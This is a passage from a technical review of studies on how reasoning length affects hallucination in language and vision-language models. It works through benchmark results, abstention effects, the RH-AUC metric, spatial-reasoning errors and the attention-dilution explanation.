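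The argument is correct but explains less of the data than it seems to. Trace length doesn't appear in either bound, so the bounds can't predict whether accuracy will level off after 300 tokens or 30,000. They also place no limit on accuracy for a fact the model has fully stored, because $I$ then equals $\log m$ and the minimum error rate comes out below zero. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts it tested but often failed to recall them. The theorem doesn't show whether more reasoning would overcome these retrieval failures.

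Zhao, Hooi and Ng accept this. They call a question information-limited if the model lacks the fact, and compute-limited if the model has the fact but needs more computation to extract it. They note that the bound weakens when some answers are much more likely than others, because a model can do well by guessing the most common one.

If accuracy stays flat as reasoning gets longer, it could be that the model never stored the missing facts, or that it stored them and more of the same reasoning doesn't help it recall them. Telling these apart would require first measuring which facts the model has stored, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* did, and then varying reasoning length on the stored facts it still fails to recall, which neither study did.

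### Adding a search tool

If missing information is the obstacle, longer reasoning should become useful once a model can look things up. The researchers tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test built from obscure, interlocking clues. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that someone wrote an article about its allegorical theme in 2023 and that a person with the same name as the article's writer once won a particular architecture medal.

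With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

The gain with search came from more accurate answers. The model declined 42.2% of the questions at the lower setting and 39.0% at the higher, so it attempted about as many at both, but its error rate on attempted questions fell from 29% to 13%. For most models on SimpleQA, by contrast, the error rate changed because they attempted more or fewer questions.

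However, a model that works longer with a search tool can also run more searches, so it may have had more evidence as well as more reasoning. The experiment supports the view that longer work helps when the model can find new information, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning about the same evidence helps. Varying the effort while giving the model a fixed set of documents would test that.

### Why switching reasoning on can still help

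These results seem to contradict the large gains that Gekhman and colleagues found when they turned reasoning on. Zhao, Hooi and Ng made the same comparison for six models, using the shortest reasoning setting for each, and also found gains. The first two columns below are their figures for SimpleQA, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Answer rate, off → on | Error rate among attempts, off → on |
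|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 44.6% → 56.3% | 54.9% → 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97.4% → 62.7% | 84.6% → 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 41.7% → 70.5% | 69.8% → 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 60.5% → 72.2% | 62.0% → 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 80.9% → 33.3% | 95.3% → 90.1% |
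| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 52.6% → 36.5% | 92.4% → 90.7% |

GPT-5 improved in every respect. It attempted more questions, got twice as many right and made fewer errors, so reasoning must have helped it recall facts. The two Qwen models recalled nothing extra. They gave fewer wrong answers because they declined far more often, perhaps because a failed attempt to recall something let them notice that they didn't know it. Gemini 2.5 Flash went the other way and attempted many more questions with about the same reliability as before. (Claude had a different prompt in each mode, which may account for some of its change.)

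The traces in these comparisons averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens, so most of the benefit comes early. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a short list of related facts provided most of the benefit of a full trace. Once a model has recalled what it can, further tokens add little.

GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA with a little reasoning, but more reasoning brought some of the errors back. It got 82.4% of the questions wrong with no reasoning, 40.6% with about 300 tokens of reasoning (low effort) and more than 55% with about 3,300 (high effort). High effort therefore appears to reduce hallucination by more than 25 points when compared with no reasoning, but to increase it by about 15 points when compared with low effort.

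The two groups also measured different things. Gekhman and colleagues mostly used pass@k, while Zhao, Hooi and Ng scored one answer per question and counted the wrong answers. Longer reasoning might therefore raise pass@k even where accuracy stays flat, but neither group measured pass@k at several lengths of real reasoning.

The measured effect of reasoning also depends on whether the model may abstain, because reasoning can turn an "I don't know" into a wrong guess. A test that forces an answer will therefore tend to make reasoning look better than one that permits abstention. Abstentions were rare in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, so reasoning had few to turn into wrong answers.

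### Effort settings in newer models

Most of these models date from 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for newer ones on a larger set of questions. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

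Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct. This rate can be misleading when accuracy changes, so the table shows wrong answers as a share of all questions, calculated by multiplying the hallucination rate in the company's *AA-Omniscience* results as of March 2026 by one minus accuracy.

| Model | Effort | Right | Wrong | Company's hallucination rate |
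|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 18% | 72% | 88% |
| | Medium | 22% | 33% | 42% |
| | High | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 28% | 62% | 86% |
| | Low | 37% | 47% | 76% |
| | Medium | 39% | 49% | 80% |
| | High | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Low | 16% | 66% | 78% |
| | High | 22% | 72% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | No reasoning | 29% | 43% | 61% |
| | Medium | 38% | 38% | 61% |
| | Extra high | 44% | 45% | 80% |
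| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 47% | 45% | 85% |
| | High | 56% | 40% | 91% |

GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 show the same pattern as before. Some reasoning reduces wrong answers considerably, but further reasoning adds some back or makes little difference. The GPT-5 mini result independently confirms the earlier finding for that model on different questions.

Gemini 3 Pro is an exception, as it got fewer questions wrong at high effort than at low effort. Its hallucination rate, as measured by the company, still went up. Many of its errors had become right answers, and it rarely declined the questions it still couldn't answer, so errors made up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

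Accuracy also rose more with effort here than in the study by Zhao, Hooi and Ng. GPT-5.2 gained six points between medium and extra high, and Gemini 3 Pro gained nine between low and high. With 6,000 questions, differences of that size are unlikely to be chance. Stronger models may store more facts that extra reasoning can reach. If so, the finding that further reasoning does not improve recall would apply mainly to weaker models. Low effort may also stop Gemini 3 Pro too early. The results don't include trace lengths for each setting, so they can't settle this.

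Hallucination rates at several effort levels do not seem to be available for any model released in 2026, but the company reports results for some 2026 models with reasoning on and off. Claude Opus 4.6 got 33% of the questions wrong with reasoning at maximum effort, compared with 42% without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 28% wrong instead of 41%. Both were also slightly more accurate with reasoning. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by eleven points, but its share of wrong answers also rose, from 37% to 42%.

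In the Sonnet results, the effort setting changed the answers slightly even with reasoning off, so differences between effort settings may not come from reasoning length alone. The low-effort version without reasoning got 38% wrong and 36% right, while the other version without reasoning got 41% wrong and 38% right.

Only partial data are available for the latest models. In April, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5's accuracy at 56% with high effort and 57% with extra high. In September, it gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The extra effort therefore did not improve the balance of right and wrong answers, though both could have risen by about the same amount. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort levels but does not give a hallucination rate for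 each. Across the company's whole set of tests, the model wrote about five times as many tokens at the highest level as at the lowest.

Differences between models are often larger than any of these effects. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which also used fewer tokens. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised version of the test without the easiest questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4% at high effort. A model can evidently reason at a high setting and still decline to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

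## Questions about images: what longer reasoning does

For questions about images, a moderate amount of reasoning can work better than very little or a lot. Liu and colleagues varied the reasoning length of five reasoning models on six tests, some of reasoning and some of perception. In their main results, which use steering, accuracy generally rose and then fell as traces got longer. Models did best on MMHal-Bench, a perception test, at short or moderate lengths, while longer traces worked better on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures.

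Capping the trace or appending "Wait" reportedly produced the same pattern. This agreement is useful because interrupted reasoning can't easily explain a fall in accuracy, though it can explain a rise.

The steering curves cover only short traces, however, up to 300 tokens for perception and 600 for reasoning. At their usual lengths, nine models averaged between 90 and 188 tokens on perception questions. The longest perception traces in this experiment were about as long as GPT-5 mini's shortest ones on SimpleQA, so the results don't show what happens after thousands of tokens. All the models were also built on a single family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Those with 7 billion parameters were more stable at long lengths than those with 3 billion, so the fall may be smaller in bigger models. Steering may also have changed the traces in ways other than length.

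Liu and colleagues also tested an empty trace, which kept the format of reasoning but had no content. Accuracy on both kinds of test fell below its level at normal lengths. Some reasoning therefore seems to help these models perceive images, or at least answer questions about them. But models trained to reason have rarely processed an empty trace, so its unfamiliarity may have caused part of the drop.

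In a comparison of eight reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on, the reasoning models did worse on all five perception tests (MMVP, MMHal-Bench, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench and Bingo). They did worse at both model sizes, which is evidence against size as the explanation. But emptying the reasoning trace didn't help, as it should have if the reasoning text alone had caused the gap, so the extra training may be responsible instead.

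### What RH-AUC measures

To compare models across several lengths, Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and a score called RH-AUC. At each length they measure accuracy on the reasoning questions, $R$, and on the perception questions, $H$. They rescale both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 (min-max normalisation), sort the points by $R$, and calculate the area under the curve:

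$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1} + H_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of lengths tested. With three invented points, the calculation goes like this:

| Trace length | Reasoning accuracy | Perception accuracy | $R$ rescaled | $H$ rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 40% | 62% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 150 tokens | 46% | 64% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 300 tokens | 50% | 56% | 1 | 0 |

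The first step contributes 0.6/2 × 1.75 = 0.525 and the second 0.4/2 × 1 = 0.2, so RH-AUC is 0.725.

If each model's scores are rescaled separately, RH-AUC hides both how accurate the model is and how much its accuracy changes. A model with perception scores of 32%, 34% and 26% would also get 0.725, although it is 30 points worse at every length. So would a model with scores of 60.6%, 60.8% and 60.0%, even though its perception hardly changed and the differences could be noise. RH-AUC also can't show whether longer reasoning helped or hurt, because the formula sorts by reasoning accuracy and would give the same result if the 50-token and 300-token rows swapped lengths.

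In the published scores, ThinkLite-VL-7B was more accurate than OpenVLThinker-7B on both perception (63.3% against 59.2%) and reasoning (50.4% against 48.9%), but its RH-AUC was lower (0.52 against 0.54). Someone choosing a model or a reasoning length would therefore learn more from the two accuracy curves than from RH-AUC.

### Weak correlations in longer traces

Huang and colleagues found weak correlations between reasoning length and hallucination in models whose traces often run to thousands of tokens. They describe the correlations for perception as generally not significant, but their table marks them as significant for four of the five models. Significance means little here because, with about 1,200 image questions, even a correlation of 0.06 passes the usual threshold.

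A correlation of 0.12, about the highest reported for perception, means that a straight-line relation with length accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in hallucination. The effect could still matter in practice. If half of a model's traces are short and half are long, and 5% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones contain a hallucination, the correlation is only about 0.09 even though the rate is twice as high for long traces.

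Correlation can also fail to detect a curved relationship. If the error rate is 30% at 100 tokens, 20% at 200 and 30% at 300, with equally many traces at each length, the correlation is exactly zero. A study that only correlates length with errors could therefore miss the rise and fall that Liu and colleagues found.

Question difficulty usually makes length look more harmful than it is, so a weak correlation is some evidence that length does not do great harm in these models. But on images, difficulty could also make length look less harmful than it is, because a model that overlooks a small detail may treat the question as easy, write little and get it wrong.

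The grading may also have made the correlations too low. The judge compared the traces with the annotated steps without access to the images, so it could miss an invented detail that none of those steps mentioned. Longer traces can contain more of these details, so the judge may have missed more hallucinations in them.

### Misleading pictures and false premises

Reasoning may do more harm when the image or the question is misleading. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, tested more than 50 models on 5,000 images. They collected 4,500 from the web, selecting misleading or factually wrong ones, and generated the other 500. Fifty annotators took part, and at least five checked each item. Each image has three multiple-choice questions:

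- The first asks about something plainly visible, such as the number of people.
- The second contains a misleading suggestion. One asks roughly how far the sun is from a person's foot.
- The third starts from a false premise. One claims that horses have evolved the intelligence of a five-year-old child and then asks whether they can play the accordion sitting down.

Average accuracy across all the models fell from 81.9% on the first question to 55.4% on the second and 45.0% on the third. These averages include ordinary chat models as well as reasoning models, so they show that the questions are misleading but not that reasoning makes the problem worse.

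To test that, Fang and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the chat models they were fine-tuned from. They measured how strongly each model favoured the right option, using logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities:

$$A = \frac{\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{best wrong}}}{\ell_{\text{highest}} - \ell_{\text{lowest}}}$$

Suppose the four options have logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, and the first is right. Then $A$ is 4/6, or 0.67. If a misleading question changes the logits to 3, 5, 1 and 0, $A$ falls to −0.4, a drop of 1.07. Among the reasoning models, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking had the smallest drop in $A$ (0.53) and QVQ-72B the largest (0.89), with Mulberry-Qwen2-VL-7B in between (0.71). Reasoning models generally had larger drops than chat models from the same family, and they were also less accurate. Each pair differs in training as well as in reasoning, so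 a more useful result is that five chat models became less accurate when told to think step by step.

Fang and colleagues explain this by comparing reasoning to search. A depth-first search follows one path to its end before trying another, while a breadth-first search explores several paths together. Fang and colleagues argue that reasoning models tend to search depth-first, so they keep developing a false premise and invent details to support it, while chat models are more cautious. Asked about the horses, for example, a depth-first reasoner might go from the animals' supposed intelligence to how they could hold the accordion.

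This resembles the factual case in which gpt-oss-20b invented a villain called "The Ark" and stuck with it. But lower accuracy could also mean that reasoning models misread the image, or that they defer more to what the user has told them. A better test would measure how often traces contain a challenge to the premise, and whether such challenges become less frequent as traces get longer. The study doesn't vary length within a model. Some of its third-level questions also hardly depend on the image. For example, general knowledge is enough to tell that horses don't play the accordion.

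### Spatial questions

Spatial relations are a common source of error even without a misleading question. Huang and colleagues categorized the errors of one reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, and found that spatial mistakes were the largest group of perceptual hallucinations.

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about position, depth and movement. Asking ordinary models to reason before answering lowered their accuracy by about three points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 59.7%, with losses on 11 of the 13 sets. Both scores came from the same model with different prompts, so training can't explain the difference.

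They also tested eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The original model scored 62.7% when answering directly and 59.7% with reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models scored below 62.7%, but six scored above 59.7%. The reasoning models' training may have made reasoning about space less harmful without making it better than a direct answer.

When Kancheti and colleagues prompted these eight models to answer without reasoning, six improved by less than two points each. GThinker lost 23 points because it produced malformed output. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found losses with empty traces, so these models may do better when asked for a direct answer than when given an empty trace.

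The clearest evidence of hallucination comes from a test in which the researchers replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when answering directly but only 43% of the time when it reasoned first. The eight reasoning models chose it between 6% and 48% of the time. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, one of them, ViGoRL, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image, gave coordinates for it, and placed the trees higher up.

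This is similar to the fall in abstention on factual questions, where longer reasoning turned many "I don't know" answers into wrong ones. The score doesn't show whether the models invented a scene each time or only preferred a definite answer, but ViGoRL's trace does contain an invented scene.

### What the model writes about the picture

Even a short trace can do this harm, because one false sentence is enough. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested eight open models on 2,850 two-choice spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. The models answered once directly and once after a short trace (at most 512 tokens for the seven ordinary models). Reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 9.2 points in six models and raised it by 2.5 points in one. Much of the loss came from computer-drawn scenes in which the nearer shape was always larger. Without those scenes,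 three models lost accuracy and one gained.

Zhang then replaced each trace with neutral text of the same length. When this filler came in a separate turn of the conversation, all eight models scored within 2.3 points of their scores when answering directly. (When it came in the same turn as the answer, one model lost nine points because the filler made it favour a particular answer letter.) So the extra tokens did little harm by themselves, and the losses must have come mainly from what the models wrote.

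Another experiment tested whether models still use the image once they have described it. Zhang took 151 photographs with questions about left and right, and mirrored them so that the correct answers reversed. When answering directly, seven models averaged 69.6 on a scale where 100 means that answers fully follow the image and 0 means that they ignore it. The average fell to 3.4 when Zhang gave each model the reasoning trace it had written for the original photograph, without the conclusion, and showed it either the original or the mirrored version.

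A false description appeared in 125 of these traces, and the image did not lead the model to correct its answer in any of them. Relying on the description might have been reasonable if it had been correct.

Across three sets of drawn scenes, Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly and wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last spatial relation in the trace was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion, for example by writing that F is in front of K and then denying that K is behind F. The remaining traces stated no relation. After writing a true relation, the models got 29.5% of questions wrong when the question asked about it in reverse, as with F and K, compared with 2.4% when the question repeated it.

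These cases don't prove that the false sentences caused the errors, so Zhang tested this by editing the sentences. When the first spatial claim in a trace was replaced with the true one and the model continued from there, five of six models were 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly. The sixth lost 12 points, partly because of how the edit was worded. Removing the claim didn't help, because the models went on to make new mistakes. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model, was 99.2% accurate on one set with a true first claim inserted and 17.6% accurate with a false one. This is good evidence that early statements in a trace can decide the answer.

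### When reasoning improves perception

According to Zhang, a short trace helps when a model describes a spatial relation more accurately than it answers directly, provided that it then draws the right conclusion. For questions with two answers, the change in accuracy is

$$\text{change} = (W - D) + (1-W)(1-a_F) - W(1-a_T)$$

where $D$ is the accuracy of direct answers and $W$ is the share of written relations that are true. The share of answers that agree with the relation is $a_T$ when the relation is true and $a_F$ when it is false. The second term counts lucky answers that contradict a false relation, and the third counts wrong answers that contradict a true one. If answers always agree with the text, the change is just $W - D$.

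The formula is an accounting identity, so it would hold whatever the cause. It is useful because it separates errors of description from errors of conclusion. Zhang applied it to 1,600 questions about overlapping shapes:

| Model | Direct answers right | Written relations true | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.2% | 93.0% | 75.1% |
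| InternVL3-8B | 63.7% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.6% | 65.9% | 60.1% |

(The middle column leaves out traces that stated no relation, which were between 1% and 17% of the total.)

Qwen3-VL-32B could already identify which shape was in front when answering directly, and it became less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. Molmo described the shapes well but often drew the wrong conclusion. The two InternVL models improved. When answering directly, they mostly chose the lower shape as the closer one, which was wrong on half of these questions. Writing out their reasoning made them rely less on this shortcut.

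Other models gained more from reasoning. InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy rose by 11.6 points. Two reasoning models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points in their usual thinking mode. When that mode was left empty and the models gave a short step-by-step answer instead, they gained 3.2 and 7.1 points. Their usual reasoning therefore worked at least as well as the short version, though the two differ in both format and length.

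Most of these gains depend on the shortcut being wrong half the time, and it may be wrong less often in photographs. On 767 questions from existing tests with photographs, short reasoning changed the accuracy of seven ordinary models by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was significant. But the effect varied by task. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on one set of questions about which of two points is closer, and rose by about 9 on questions about which object is higher. An overall score could therefore mislead a user who cares about one kind of question.

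### GPT-5 and the 2026 models

The losses are much smaller in stronger models, and some models have none. Kancheti and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with and without a request to reason. With reasoning, GPT-5 lost 0.65 points and GPT-5-nano lost 1.23, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gained 0.5 or less. They see the two losses as part of the trend found in the open models, but changes this small in both directions are closer to no effect.

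One proposed explanation is that OpenAI's models do better because they write less. GPT-5-mini's visible reasoning was about 350 characters long, compared with 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. However, the Qwen model scored only 0.64 points lower with reasoning than without. GPT-5-mini may also have done more reasoning that wasn't visible, so the comparison is weak evidence that keeping reasoning short prevents perceptual errors.

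Zhang tested six models available in 2026 on a difficult set of overlapping shapes, with thin overlaps, blur and low contrast:

| Model | Direct answers right | Right after visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% |

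None of the six models got significantly worse, and GPT-6 Astra improved slightly on a measure of how well it told the two depth orders apart. But these models often reason in hidden text even when asked for a direct answer, so both columns may include reasoning.

Zhang could also compare the usual high effort with the lowest available setting for four of the models. High effort made Qwen3.8-Max somewhat worse at telling the depth orders apart and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash somewhat better. It made no clear difference to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, though Claude still reasoned on 90% of questions at its lowest setting. These results come from simple shapes and two effort levels, so they can't show how the models would do on photographs or whether accuracy peaks between those levels.

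Some of the newer models can also look at the image again after describing it. Zhang showed each model a trace it had written earlier and a picture in which the two shapes had swapped depth. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture about as often as when they started afresh. The other three mostly followed their old text, as the open models had. Zhang had turned off reasoning for those three when they answered, whereas Claude always reasoned at that point and GPT-6 Astra usually did. More reasoning may therefore have helped the models notice the conflict, but it can't be the whole explanation, because on an easier set GPT-6 Astra followed the picture in 59 pairs of questions without using any reasoning tokens.

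Noticing that a picture has changed is easier than noticing one's own mistake. In 17 of the 150 difficult cases, Claude had described the original picture wrongly. When shown that picture again with its earlier text, it usually repeated the error.

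## Whether declining attention to the image explains the errors

Liu and colleagues give the most common explanation for why long reasoning can harm perception, which is that the model's attention shifts from the image to the growing text, so it relies more on its language prior.

Researchers have found the decline in attention in nearly every model they examined. The evidence that it causes the errors is much weaker.

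### How much of the decline is automatic

A model's attention weights add up to one, so each new token takes some weight away from the others. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, a method for reducing hallucination in image descriptions, give this as the reason for the decline. The model assigns each token $j$ a score $z_j$, and the visual attention share, the fraction of attention that falls on image tokens, is

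$$S = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} e^{z_j}}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} e^{z_j} + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{z_j}}$$

New text adds to the denominator of the visual attention share but not to the numerator, so the share falls even if all tokens get equal weight. Suppose an image takes up 576 tokens. With equal weights, as the text grows from 100 to 1,100 tokens, the share falls from 85% to 34%, a relative fall of 60%.

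The automatic fall is steeper if image tokens get less weight than text tokens. If each image token gets one fortieth of the weight of a text token, the image tokens' combined share falls from 12.6% to 1.3%, a drop of about 90%. Even a very large decline therefore doesn't prove that a model has begun to favour text over the image.

Dilution of this kind doesn't change the ratios of attention between existing tokens. It reduces attention to the image and to the user's question in the same proportion, and it doesn't affect which part of the image gets the most attention. A change in these ratios would be evidence that something else is happening too.

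Dilution may also do little harm. Zhang replaced short traces with neutral text, which should have diluted attention to the image about as much as the real traces did. The neutral text hardly changed accuracy when it came in a separate turn, though this may not hold for much longer traces.

### Measurements of the decline

Yang and colleagues measured attention in eight models as they described 500 photographs in up to 512 tokens each. Between the first and last twentieth of a description, the share of attention on the image fell by 53% to 80% in seven of the models and by 26% in InstructBLIP, which represents an image with only 32 tokens. The models were only writing captions, so the decline isn't specific to reasoning.

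False objects tended to appear later in a caption than real ones, by 5% to 22% of the caption's length, depending on the model. But average attention to the image was only 0.1% to 9.7% lower for the false objects. This is small compared with the overall decline in attention, though averaging over the whole network could hide a larger difference in the parts that matter most for vision.

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) also found that hallucinated words cluster late in long descriptions and are markedly more common among the 30% of words with the lowest visual attention.

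Attention is always lower near the end of a caption, so neither study shows that low attention caused the false words. A model may mention the obvious objects first and then run out of things it can identify with confidence, much as GPT-4o seemed to run out of well-known facts in long biographies. Comparing real and false objects mentioned at the same point in a caption would help separate these explanations.

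In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) measured attention while eight models wrote out their reasoning on four image tests. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The decline also appeared when they looked only at the strongest attention to the image anywhere in the network.

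Their curves extend to a length that only a fifth of the responses reach, so the later points come from longer responses. These may be about different kinds of questions, which could account for part of the decline.

Liu and colleagues used steering to extend a model's reasoning and compared its attention at two lengths. With longer reasoning, the model attended less to the image and more to the user's instruction. Dilution alone would not explain this shift, since the instruction stays the same length and should lose attention too. However, steering alters the hidden states from which the model calculates its attention, so the steering itself may have caused the shift. Liu and colleagues present this result as attention maps and don't give percentages.

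### Attention to the relevant part of the image

A model could attend less to the image overall and still attend to the relevant part. To test this, Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, had two annotators mark the regions needed to answer 900 questions, 300 each from MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro (a test of expert-level science questions with images). They ran three reasoning models on all the questions.

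For each model, the researchers chose the six adjacent layers whose attention best picked out the relevant regions in a separate set of 100 images. They measured attention at seven points, from the first token of the trace to the last token of the answer. In these layers, the image received 8% to 17% of attention at the start and 1% to 4% at the end.

The table shows how far attention fell, as a percentage of its starting value:

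| Model | Test | Whole image | Relevant region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | MathVista | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| | HallusionBench | 64.6% | 56.8% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MathVista | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| | HallusionBench | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| | HallusionBench | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 82.4% | 78.8% |

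Attention to the relevant region fell by more than half in all nine cases. (The smallest fall is 53.3% in the paper's text but 56.8% in its table.) Raghu and Pandev conclude that the models disengage from the evidence rather than just redistributing their attention harmlessly.

But attention to the relevant region fell about as much as attention to the whole image, which is what dilution alone would produce. In both Qwen models, the relevant region's share of visual attention even rose slightly. The models seem to have still located the evidence while giving the whole image less weight.

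The link between attention and errors varied by test. On HallusionBench, visual attention over the whole trace was 0.75 to 1.05 standard deviations lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Some of this gap was already present at the first token, before any reasoning had accumulated. In GLM, the gap was largest at that point (0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 at the end). The growing length of the trace can't explain a gap at the first token, so some images or questions probably led to both low attention and errors. In the smaller Qwen model, the gap grew from 0.36 to 1.04, which fits the proposed mechanism better.

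On MathVista, wrong answers began with more visual attention than right ones, and total attention over the trace had no clear relation to accuracy.

### Confident answers with little attention to the image

Raghu and Pandev suspected that low attention is most dangerous when the model is also confident. They measured confidence by entropy, which is low when the model strongly prefers one next token over the alternatives. They then fitted the equation

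$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_V V + \beta_{EV} E V + \beta_L L$$

where $E$ is entropy, $V$ is visual attention over the trace and $L$ is the length of the response, each measured in standard deviations from its average. For a response with above-average confidence and below-average visual attention, $E$ and $V$ are both negative and their product is positive. A negative $\beta_{EV}$ then lowers the predicted chance of a right answer.

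On MMMU-Pro, $\beta_{EV}$ was −0.41 for GLM and −0.61 for the larger Qwen model, both statistically significant. A coefficient of −0.61 means that when a response is one standard deviation below average in both entropy and attention, the odds of a right answer fall by almost half, on top of the separate effects of entropy and attention. On MathVista, the coefficients were close to zero or slightly positive.

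The researchers suggest that a model can often take the numbers from a MathVista diagram and calculate without looking back at it, while MMMU-Pro questions require it to look at the image repeatedly. This is plausible, but the tests differ in other ways, and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the larger Qwen model runs from −1.36 to −0.14. Results on HallusionBench were weak and mixed because too few responses combined high confidence with low attention to the image.

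Visual attention could also predict errors only because longer responses have less of it. To check this, Raghu and Pandev trained predictors that used only attention and length. They trained each predictor on one test and applied it to another, which gave 18 combinations across the three models. Attention contributed more than length in 10 of them. Even with length included, more attention was associated with more correct answers in 148 of 180 fits.

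So attention contains some information that length does not. But 10 out of 18 is close to an even split, so attention is hardly a better predictor than length. Adding attention to an entropy-based predictor improved it in only 4 of 18 combinations. A rule that rejected the accepted answers with the least visual attention helped in 6 combinations and hurt in 12.

The length control doesn't adjust for difficulty. Among responses of the same length, harder questions may produce both less attention to the image and more errors. The study also excluded responses that hit the 8,192-token limit, which removed 125 of the smaller Qwen model's 300 responses on MMMU-Pro. Raghu and Pandev acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that establishing a cause would require changing how much the model attends to the image.

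### Attending to the image and still getting it wrong

Raghu and Pandev cite *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) as evidence that models can attend to the correct region of an image and still answer wrongly. The cited study examined ordinary models at single points in their responses, so it doesn't show how often this happens in long reasoning.

Other errors come from attending to the wrong part of the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,500 yes/no questions about objects that were absent from photographs, and the model wrongly answered yes to 453. For each wrong answer, they found the object in the photograph that received the most attention relative to its size in the model's middle layers, then masked that object and asked again.

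In 136 cases with suitable controls, masking a labelled object corrected 23.5% of the hallucinations, compared with 2.2% for masking an equally large area without one. The model had apparently treated something else in the picture as evidence for an object that wasn't there. Increasing its attention to the whole image could make such an error worse.

The researchers measured these answers at their first token, so no accumulated text could have drawn attention away from the image. This kind of hallucination can therefore occur without long text, though long text might add to it.

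The same study also gives some support to the idea that errors come from using the image too little. When an object was present, masking it lowered the model's preference for "yes" over "no" more than masking an equal area elsewhere did. The difference was almost six times as large when the model had originally answered correctly as when it had missed the object. The comparison covers only 63 missed objects, but it suggests that use of the relevant region matters more than total attention to the image.

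### Deleting the image partway through

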